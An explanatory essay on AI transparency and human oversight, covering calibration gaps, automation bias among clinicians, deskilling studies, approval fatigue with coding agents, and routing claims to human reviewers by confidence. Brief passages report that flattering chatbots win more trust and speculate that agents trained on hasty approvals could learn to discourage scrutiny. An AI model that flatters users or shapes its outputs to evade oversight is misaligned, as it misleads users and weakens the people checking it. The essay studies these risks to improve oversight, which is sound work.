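Outsiders have tried to measure how much developers disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. They asked the companies for reports on their practices, gathered the information themselves for six of them, and discussed the results with the companies. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in a middle group that averaged 36.

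Companies tended to publish many test results but too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and the tests, so a buyer cannot tell how much of a high score comes from questions the model was trained on.

The average score had been 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Part of the overall fall may come from stricter scoring, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that the researchers made the criteria for several indicators more demanding. But part of it comes from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

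The index measures corporate openness well but is a poor guide to whether users know a system's limits. Of its 100 indicators, 34 concern data, computing power and other resources used to build the model. A company could score well on all of these without telling a hospital anything about how its model fails. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which suggests customers who ask for documents are more likely to get them.

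*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents across six categories of information: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. A separate index for agents makes sense because an agent's limits depend on its tools and permissions as well as its model. For example, a hospital using an agent to page surgeons would need to know which actions the agent can take without approval, and it cannot learn this from a model card for the underlying model.

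### What the model knows and what people think it knows

Chatbot users seldom read any of these documents. They judge each answer by what is on the screen. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed participants questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

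People who read the model's ordinary explanations overestimated its accuracy. They also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's confidence did. Steyvers and colleagues call the first problem the calibration gap and the second the discrimination gap. For example, a model might be 95% confident about one registration deadline and 55% confident about another, but explain both in the same assured tone. A voter who gives each answer an 80% chance of being right trusts the second too much and the first too little.

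When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed. The models in these experiments are now old, but the problem will persist in any product that has information about its uncertainty and leaves it out of the answer.

### "I'm not sure", percentages and standing notices

Expressing doubt in an AI system's answers can reduce overreliance, meaning that people accept fewer wrong answers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which 404 participants answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear,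 but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

As with decisions that a system marks as uncertain, the benefit of expressing doubt depends on whether the chatbot does so mainly when its answers are wrong. A chatbot that expressed doubt at random would not help users find the errors.

A standing notice that the system can make mistakes has the same drawback, because it applies to every answer. It can make people more cautious, but it cannot help them decide which answers to doubt. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) suggests that general caution achieves little. In the experiment, 400 participants answered logic questions and estimated quantities in pictures, saw a language model's advice, and answered again. A disclaimer was one of three measures meant to improve their use of the advice. The measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally failed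 to produce appropriate reliance, which also requires people to accept correct advice.

Numerical confidence distinguishes one answer from another. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's (2020) *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, people predicted whether a person's income was above $50,000 with the help of an AI's prediction. Seeing the AI's confidence helped them trust it more when it deserved trust, but this alone did not make their decisions more accurate. Someone who learns that the AI is only 55% confident still needs a better source of information, and these participants had little knowledge to add. A radiologist who sees 55% confidence on a scan can examine the images and the patient's history, so the same number should be more useful in a hospital.

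### Why longer explanations are more convincing

Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When a person explains something, length is often a reasonable sign of knowledge, because someone who knows nothing about a subject usually runs out of things to say. But a language model can write five fluent paragraphs supporting a wrong date as easily as a right one. The extra detail also gives readers more to check, so a busy reader is more likely to accept the whole explanation because it is well written.

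Long answers can distort test scores as well as mislead readers. OpenAI notes that longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria in HealthBench, and that developers could inflate scores by making answers longer. It therefore deducts 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

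Developers may have little commercial reason to correct the effect. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which people preferred and trusted more flattering models over less flattering ones. A company that measures only user satisfaction could therefore make its product more persuasive but less reliable. Dhanorkar and colleagues warn, citing other research, that superficial features of an explanation can lead people to misread it. Explanations are still useful when they contain something the reader can verify quickly, such as a link to the official election calendar or an outline of the suspected bleed.

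### Who has to do the checking?

Supporters of disclosure argue that it lets users rely on a system's strengths and be careful where the system is weak. The experiment with medical questions supports this view, since a few words of doubt led to more right answers. Critics reply that disclosure moves responsibility to users who cannot check the system's outputs. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users. Companies and policymakers tell them to "audit" and "double-check" outputs, but the means of doing so are "virtually absent".

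Even experienced software developers, who have more skill and better tools for checking an AI system's work than most users, take shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 who used coding agents at least weekly. Because so much code was difficult to review, developers used rules of thumb, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The sample is too small to show how common such shortcuts are, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company.

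The critics are right about general notices, which leave users to check the output even when they can't. A voter who sees "check important information" can call the election office, but a patient who sees the same words under a chatbot's reading of a head scan cannot check it without a radiologist.

This is a poor reason to disclose less, however, because the hospital cannot decide where to use a tool, or whom to assign to it, without knowing how it fails. The critics' argument is better understood as a demand that each limit be disclosed to someone who can act on it. If the user cannot, the deployer should check the output first or have the system withhold it. An automatic check of dates against the official calendar would help a voter far more than a warning.

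### A usable statement of limits for the CT tool

A useful statement for the radiologists would fit on one page and connect each limit to an action. The figures in this example are invented and assume a test on 10,000 scans, of which 1,000 showed bleeding.

| What the statement covers | What it could contain |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | Version 4.2, for head scans of adults without contrast dye, on the listed scanners. Do not use it on children. |
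| Missed bleeds | The tool missed 60 of 100 thin bleeds along the skull and 40 of 900 other bleeds. |
| A scan without a flag | About one in 87 still showed bleeding. Look along the skull first. |
| A scan with a flag | One flag in three was a false alarm. |
| Untested cases | Nobody has tested the tool on patients with earlier skull surgery. Read these scans without it. |
| Problems | Report missed bleeds to the safety officer, who can suspend the tool. |

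Counts are better than percentages alone because they show how much evidence there is. With 60 misses in 100 thin bleeds, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 50% and 70%. The hospital also has to adapt the statement to its own patients. If only 5% of its scans show bleeding, instead of the 10% in the test, about half of the flags will be false alarms even though the tool works just as well.

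The reminder to look along the skull should not appear on every unflagged scan. That would be 8,650 of the 10,000 scans, and radiologists would soon ignore it, as people ignore other notices they see constantly. The hospital could teach radiologists this check in training and show the reminder only for patients more likely to have thin bleeds, such as older people who have fallen. A few weeks later, the safety officer could ask the radiologists which bleeds the tool misses most often. If most don't know, the hospital has to find a better way to tell them.

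## Do human overseers catch the errors?

A radiologist who knows which bleeds the CT tool tends to miss still has to spot them. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and an overseer checks them all. The overseer detects 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct outputs. The overseer therefore fixes 12 errors and misses 8, but also overrides 49 of the 980 correct outputs. If every wrong rejection becomes a new error, the total rises from 20 errors to 57.

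The balance worsens as the system improves, because the overseer has fewer errors to find and slightly more correct outputs to reject by mistake. The overseer is the same throughout the table.

| Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Errors fixed | Correct outputs rejected | Share of rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| 50 | 30 | 48 | 39% |
| 20 | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| 5 | 3 | 50 | 6% |
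| 1 | 0.6 | 50 | 1% |

This overseer removes more errors than they add only if the system gets more than about 77 outputs in 1,000 wrong. But a wrong rejection, such as an unnecessary second scan, often does less harm than a missed error. If 20 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, checking every output is worthwhile, leaving aside staff time, when a missed error is more than about four times as bad as a wrong rejection. If five are wrong, a missed error has to be about 17 times as bad. Making the overseer more suspicious doesn't easily solve the problem, because an overseer who rejects more outputs will usually reject more correct ones too.

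The 60% and 5% are invented. Experiments give some idea of how real people perform, although few of them measure both rates.

### When people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together. To compare results across tasks, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

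On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

In the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One experiment in the analysis shows both effects with the same kind of participants, the same screen layout and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

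In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a radiologist does when signing a diagnosis. The results varied widely, so the average is a poor predictor for any one hospital. The experiments measured task performance, but a person may be worth having for other reasons, such as being accountable to a patient or a claimant.

The pattern has not changed since 2023, although AI has improved greatly. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people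 or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The margins of error of the two analyses overlap, so the loss has not clearly grown. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, which they describe as a sanity test.

### Experts who follow wrong advice

Averages do not show what happens when the AI is wrong, which is when oversight is needed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. For example, a radiologist makes an error of omission by overlooking a faint bleed because the CT tool flagged nothing.

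Experience only partly protects against this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which very experienced readers assessed mammograms with an AI's suggestions. They were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. They therefore corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors, so the 60% in the example above seems high. The gap between the two figures overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, though, because correct ones may have improved the readers' accuracy.

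*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study that compared the decisions 223 health professionals made with and without AI advice. Correct advice made an accurate decision much more likely, but wrong advice pushed accuracy well below what participants achieved without AI. Other research in the review found that non-specialists and trainees agreed with wrong outputs more often, and that people deferred more when an output was hard to check independently.

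Doctors also appear to have ignored some correct advice from GPT-4 in a randomised study of written cases cited by *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Access to the model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well alone. A later trial, on patient-care tasks, found a modest improvement.

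In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors identify rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. When the model's answers were biased, the less experienced doctors lost much of this benefit, and having the model reason further did not restore it. Doctors who most need the help are therefore often the least able to tell when it is wrong.

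### Does routine use of AI erode skill?

An overseer's ability may also change over time. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out suspicious growths. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

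The Hospitalist reports that the researchers had expected experienced doctors to be less affected. It also reports that once the centres had the AI, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. Doctors are therefore unlikely to have kept the easier patients for the AI. But the comparison of earlier with later months was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the researchers as concluding only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection.

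A more careful study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the effect. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

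| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after using the AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by an estimated 7%, with a plausible range from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall. The Norwegian result is consistent with a small loss of skill but is evidence against one that large, although the two studies counted different growths. The Norwegian evidence is also limited because three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. In addition, the AI had no measurable effect on the experienced doctors' performance while they used it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

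An editorial titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites a further study, by Okumura and colleagues, as reassuring. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel cancer detection, rightly calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. Skill loss is a plausible risk, but researchers have observed it once and failed to confirm it.

### How developers check coding agents

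A radiologist reviews one image and one score, but an agent can change dozens of files in a few minutes. The 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 oversaw their coding agents in four ways. They set limits and standing instructions beforehand, worked out a plan with the agent, watched it run, and reviewed the result.

Developers rarely watched the agent run, and most never read its reasoning trace as it worked. One reason may be that they broke work into small tasks, which an agent finishes quickly and a person can test separately. In the interviews, they talked most about reviewing the result. They found code they had not written harder to understand, so even changing a font size could take a long time. Each time the agent fixed something, they had to review everything again in case it had changed other parts of the code.

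To cope, they relied on four shortcuts:

- judging the agent's work by its plan
- treating code that passed its tests as correct
- skimming summaries and outputs for anything odd
- trusting the agent in areas they did not know

The last of these is the most worrying, because it removes the check where the developer is least able to notice a mistake. One developer released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and was reassured when they agreed, although two models can make the same mistake.

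The developers took shortcuts only on some work. One read and approved every line of serious software, and several let agents run freely only on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary because there was more output than anyone could read. Interviews cannot show how many errors the shortcuts let through. If the tests are good, relying on them may be more effective than having a tired person read the output.

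### Approval fatigue

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic has since measured approval fatigue in an experiment with Claude Code, its coding agent.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

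Anthropic compared the testers with a classifier, an automated check that decides which commands may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had let through, so requiring a tester's approval as well would have raised the total to 943, an improvement of about half a percentage point.

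Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was announcing that the classifier would replace manual approval as the default setting. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and someone protecting a real database might check more carefully. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, so the comparison leaves out false alarms, which are half of the calculation at the start of this section. But the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so real users could do three times better and still miss most of them.

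Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission requests, a rate that would be appropriate if 97% of the commands were safe. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Some of those rejections surely reflect users' preferences rather than errors in the plans, but they show that the same people exercise judgement when an agent asks them about something they understand and care about.

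### Twice the output, with no larger share reversed

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that a mid-sized software company was undoing a larger share of its code after a push to use AI. If human review is this weak, such an increase would be expected soon after a company lets agents write most of its code. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year. Output per developer did double, but the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes went in.

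This is evidence against the more pessimistic view, since a sharp fall in quality would probably have shown up in such figures. It does not show that human reviewers caught the errors, because they were doing less of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

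The number of pull requests had roughly tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Most of the extra pull requests were approved without comment. Either the automated reviewers caught enough of the errors, or the agents' code needed less correction than people had feared. The researchers warn that counting reversals does not detect slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair. A growing volume of new changes can also hide a problem by lowering the share that are reversals.

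The human reviewers were still doing some checking. AI-written changes drew about 9% more comments than similar changes by the same developers in the same month.

Human code review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. In a typical period, human reviewers looked at a smaller share of changes with traceable AI use than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on changes with traceable AI use as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes without it. Comments therefore also fell on code not known to come from AI, although some developers may have used AI without leaving a trace.

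### The irony of automation

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. A company automates a job because the machine does the routine work better, and keeps a person to take over when the machine fails. But the person then practises the work less and follows events less closely, and so is least prepared when the company needs them. As the automation improves, the cases left for the person become rarer and harder.

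The arithmetic at the start of this section holds the overseer's detection rate at 60% however good the system becomes. If Bainbridge is right, that rate falls as the system improves, so the balance worsens faster than the table shows.

Mitchell and colleagues extend the irony to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, an agent produces more than a person can follow, so the person tires and takes shortcuts. Because the agent now does the work, the person's skill and critical thinking weaken, and they catch fewer errors. The developer may then treat the person's hasty approvals as a sign of success and train the next model on them. That model learns to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and the next overseer looks even less closely.

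The evidence is much stronger for some of these links than for others.

| Link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People take shortcuts when agents produce too much | Interviews with developers and records of code review | Observed, without a count of missed errors |
| Attention fades over repeated approvals | Anthropic's experiment | Measured, in paid testers |
| Skill weakens with routine AI use | Colonoscopy studies | Measured, with conflicting results |
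| Weaker skill means that people catch fewer AI errors | Research on earlier kinds of automation | Inferred |
| Training on hasty approvals produces agents that discourage scrutiny | Research on flattering chatbots | Inferred |

The colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors find growths without AI help. Neither tested whether the doctors had become worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, which is the skill an overseer needs. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between brain areas. This evidence is about writing, and lower connectivity during a task does not show that someone would overlook an agent's error.

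The final step is the most speculative, and Mitchell and colleagues call the whole cycle a potential feedback loop. People prefer chatbots that agree with them, and a model trained on approval could learn to exploit that preference. But developers can train on other signals, such as whether the code works. Nobody has followed the same overseers and successive versions of an agent long enough to see the cycle happen.

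The slogan also covers two problems, lapses in attention and loss of skill, which call for different responses. A tester who approves a dangerous command after 50 requests may be alert again the next morning, but a doctor who has lost the ability to spot an adenoma may need months of practice to recover it. Lapses in attention are better documented, and they are enough to make constant approval a poor safeguard even if skills never fade.

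Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because users judge a search engine's results but must authorise an agent's actions while it is carrying out a long plan. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Users of Claude Code have adapted, but often by checking less. Anthropic found that by June 2026 nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had created standing permissions for shell commands, most of them broad enough to allow almost anything.

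### When human review helps

According to Gaube and colleagues, whether an overseer detects errors depends on how easy the errors are to spot, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work.

The reviewer should be better than the system at the cases they review, even if the system is better on average. A CT tool may be more accurate than most radiologists over 1,000 scans but worse at detecting thin bleeds along the skull, so a radiologist who concentrates on those can improve the result. As AI improves, reviewers will meet this condition on fewer tasks, and a hospital would have to check whether its radiologists still meet it with each new version of the tool.

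Independent evidence also helps overseers catch errors. A radiologist has the images and the patient's history, and can form an opinion without the tool. A doctor who has only a chatbot's fluent diagnosis of a rare disease has much less to check it against, and people defer to a tool most when its output is hard to check.

Human review works better on a few important decisions than on a stream of routine ones. A person who approves 200 harmless commands gets no practice at recognising a dangerous one. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, which suggests this pattern, although the figures come from ordinary use and not from an experiment.

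Human review is worthwhile only when errors are common or serious enough to outweigh the correct outputs that reviewers will wrongly reject. Checking every café's opening hours isn't worthwhile. Checking every payment above a large sum may be, even if nearly all of them are right, because a wrong rejection leads to a phone call, while a missed error could lose the whole sum.

People and AI seem to do better together when each handles a different part of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant. With more studies, Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that some division of labour was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of people or AI did better alone. They caution that this comparison is between different experiments, so the tasks that are easy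 to divide may be the ones on which people and AI work well together anyway.

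## What makes human oversight effective?

An organisation can create conditions that help overseers catch more errors, but it first has to decide each overseer's role.

### The task and its oversight

Gaube and colleagues' framework has a task layer for the work and an oversight layer for supervising it. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, its users and the organisation's routines. In the hospital, these are finding bleeds, the CT tool, the radiologist and the protocols for reporting scans. The oversight layer has similar parts: a goal of reducing risk, the people assigned to it, their time and reporting channels, and sometimes its own software. A radiologist who uses the tool for a diagnosis and also reports its faults belongs to both layers.

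The oversight layer usually needs three kinds of oversight.

| Kind | In the hospital | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist checks the output for one patient | Override it before it causes harm |
| Systemic | The safety officer and the developer study results over weeks | Restrict the tool to certain patients, or have it retrained |
| Compliance | A compliance officer checks legal and contractual duties | Require the hospital or provider to fix a breach |

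Some faults are visible only to systemic oversight. Suppose the hospital scans 100 patients with bleeds a month, and the tool's misses rise from 10 to 20. If ten radiologists share the scans, each sees about one extra miss, which looks like bad luck. The safety officer who adds up the misses sees a total that chance alone would produce about once in 500 months.

Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for recording who monitors what and who may intervene. When they tried it on a hiring system, they found two official overseers who could each have left a problem for the other to handle.

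Oversight can have three aims, each more demanding than the last. Handover requires a person to take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, as radiologists do when the CT tool crashes. Error detection requires them to notice when a working system produces a bad output. Synergy requires them to correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, so that person and system together do better than either would alone. In experiments where the AI was better than the person, the combination usually did no better than the AI alone. A hospital should specify which aim it has, because radiologists who can take over smoothly when the tool crashes may still miss most of its errors.

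### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power: they can change the outcome. A stop button that does nothing gives them none.
- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation to see the risk and choose a remedy.
- Self-control: they can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving cars for hours may be unable to keep their mind on the job.
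- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk. A racist overseeing university admissions could use the power to override for the opposite purpose.

On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what they do about the risk. A caseworker who cannot change a decision, or cannot know that it is wrong, is therefore the wrong person to blame for it. People seem to share this intuition. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash than participants who had such a choice.

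The conditions are more useful for finding out why oversight fails than for proving that it works. "Enough" knowledge means enough to reduce the risk, so a radiologist who misses the tool's errors fails the condition by definition, and the hospital still has to count the misses to know whether oversight works. Once it knows that its radiologists miss thin bleeds, it can ask whether they lack information, time, concentration or the authority to disagree, and each answer calls for a different remedy.

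Overseers' intentions depend partly on how the organisation designs their job. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to hire the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. If the only way to correct unfairness is to interview people the software ranked lower, the two duties conflict. Making overseers account for their decisions can also backfire. If they have to file a report every time they override the system, they may let a doubtful output pass. An organisation could reduce this pressure by also asking for reasons for a sample of approvals.

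### Which 100 cases should a person review?

Most organisations cannot review everything, so their most important design decision is often which cases a person sees. Suppose the welfare office's system decides 1,000 claims a day and gets 40 wrong, and the office's staff can review only 100. Assume, as in the previous section, that reviewers correct 60% of the wrong decisions they see and overturn 5% of the right ones. These rates and the figures below are invented.

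If the office picks the 100 claims at random, they contain about 4 errors. The reviewers correct 2.4 of these but wrongly change 4.8 of the 96 correct decisions. This leaves 42.4 errors for the day, slightly more than the 40 with no review.

Now suppose the system gives each claim a confidence score, and the scores are well calibrated.

| Average confidence | Claims | Errors | Errors corrected if reviewed | Right decisions spoiled if reviewed |
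|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 100 | 24 | 14.4 | 3.8 |
| 96% | 300 | 12 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| 99.3% | 600 | 4 | 2.4 | 29.8 |

Reviewing the 100 least certain claims reduces the day's errors from 40 to 29.4, with the same staff as the random review. Hiring reviewers for the next 300 claims would undo much of this improvement, because they would introduce twice as many errors as they corrected. With these reviewers, a claim is worth checking only if it has more than about an 8% chance of being wrong.

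The office should also consider the stakes, for example by multiplying each claim's chance of error by the harm an error would do. It would then review a claim with a 2% chance of wrongly cutting off a family's whole income before one with a 10% chance of a trivial mistake.

### Why poor calibration defeats this

Suppose the system again makes 40 errors, but 30 of them are in claims with foreign documents, which it misreads while reporting 99% confidence. Only 2 errors are among the 100 least certain claims. The reviewers correct 1.2 errors and wrongly overturn 4.9 correct decisions, leaving 43.7 errors at the end of the day.

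| Claims reviewed | Errors among them | Errors at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 |
| 100 at random | 4 | 42.4 |
| 100 least certain, good scores | 24 | 29.4 |
| 100 least certain, misleading scores | 2 | 43.7 |

Using misleading scores to choose which claims people review is slightly worse than choosing at random. It also gives false reassurance, because the office believes that people are checking the risky claims when no one is looking at the foreign documents.

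Exaggerating confidence equally on every claim does less damage, because the claims stay in the same order and the 100 least certain are still the right ones to check. But a fixed threshold would fail, because if the office reviews only claims below 80%, reviewers won't see a claim that the system reports at 90% when it should report 76%.

To protect itself, the office can have an official decide some of the high-confidence claims without seeing the system's answer. If the official decides 20 a day, chosen at random from the 900 claims that reviewers don't see, that makes 400 in a month of 20 working days. If the scores are good, the system will be wrong on about 7 of the 400. In the case of the foreign documents, it will be wrong on about 17, and most of those errors will have the same cause.

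### Routing in practice

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing on a task that companies already face, checking whether sentences written by a chatbot are true. An AI checker searched the web and judged each of 1,918 sentences 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict. The checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual paid online raters and 80.6% when several raters voted on each sentence.

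The raters were still better on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower. Their vote was right on 71.3% of those sentences, compared with 60.5% for the checker. Using the vote on those sentences and the checker on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain disappeared once people also took over sentences on which the checker was more than about 74% confident, just as the welfare office would lose by reviewing its next 300 claims.

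The improvement took a lot of work. With more than five ratings per sentence, people had to make about 1,500 judgements to remove a net 30 errors. The raters were not trained fact-checkers, so specialists might do better.

Breast screening provides much stronger evidence, because the people overseeing the AI are experts and the outcome measured is cancer. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this routine or to a version supported by AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent low-risk and intermediate-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two. The software also gave the radiologists decision support.

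| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI support did not make this figure much worse, and it succeeded. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. This is consistent with *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, which reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader. At that rate, 100 women need about 110 readings instead of the 200 required when every examination is read twice, a reduction of about 45%.

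The trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from routing, because the software also helped radiologists read the images. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Because a radiologist still read every image, the trial supports concentrating human attention but not removing it.

### Judging first, and pausing

People who see the AI's answer before forming their own judgement tend to look for evidence that supports it. If they record their own judgement first, they can compare the two. The record also lets the organisation measure how well its people do without the AI.

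Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions. Some participants immediately saw the advice and an explanation. Others had to answer before seeing them, wait 30 seconds for them, or click a button to ask for them. The table pools the last three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another.

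| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice after answering, waiting or asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Making people think first more than tripled their success when the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Their overall success barely changed. Judging from the figures, they did roughly five percentage points worse when the AI was right, presumably because they rejected some good advice. This approach suits a hospital where a missed error is much worse than an unnecessary second look, but it helps little where all mistakes are equally bad.

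These designs may also be unpopular. Participants found them more complex. The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they performed with it when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses between interfaces based on user satisfaction could therefore pick the less safe one.

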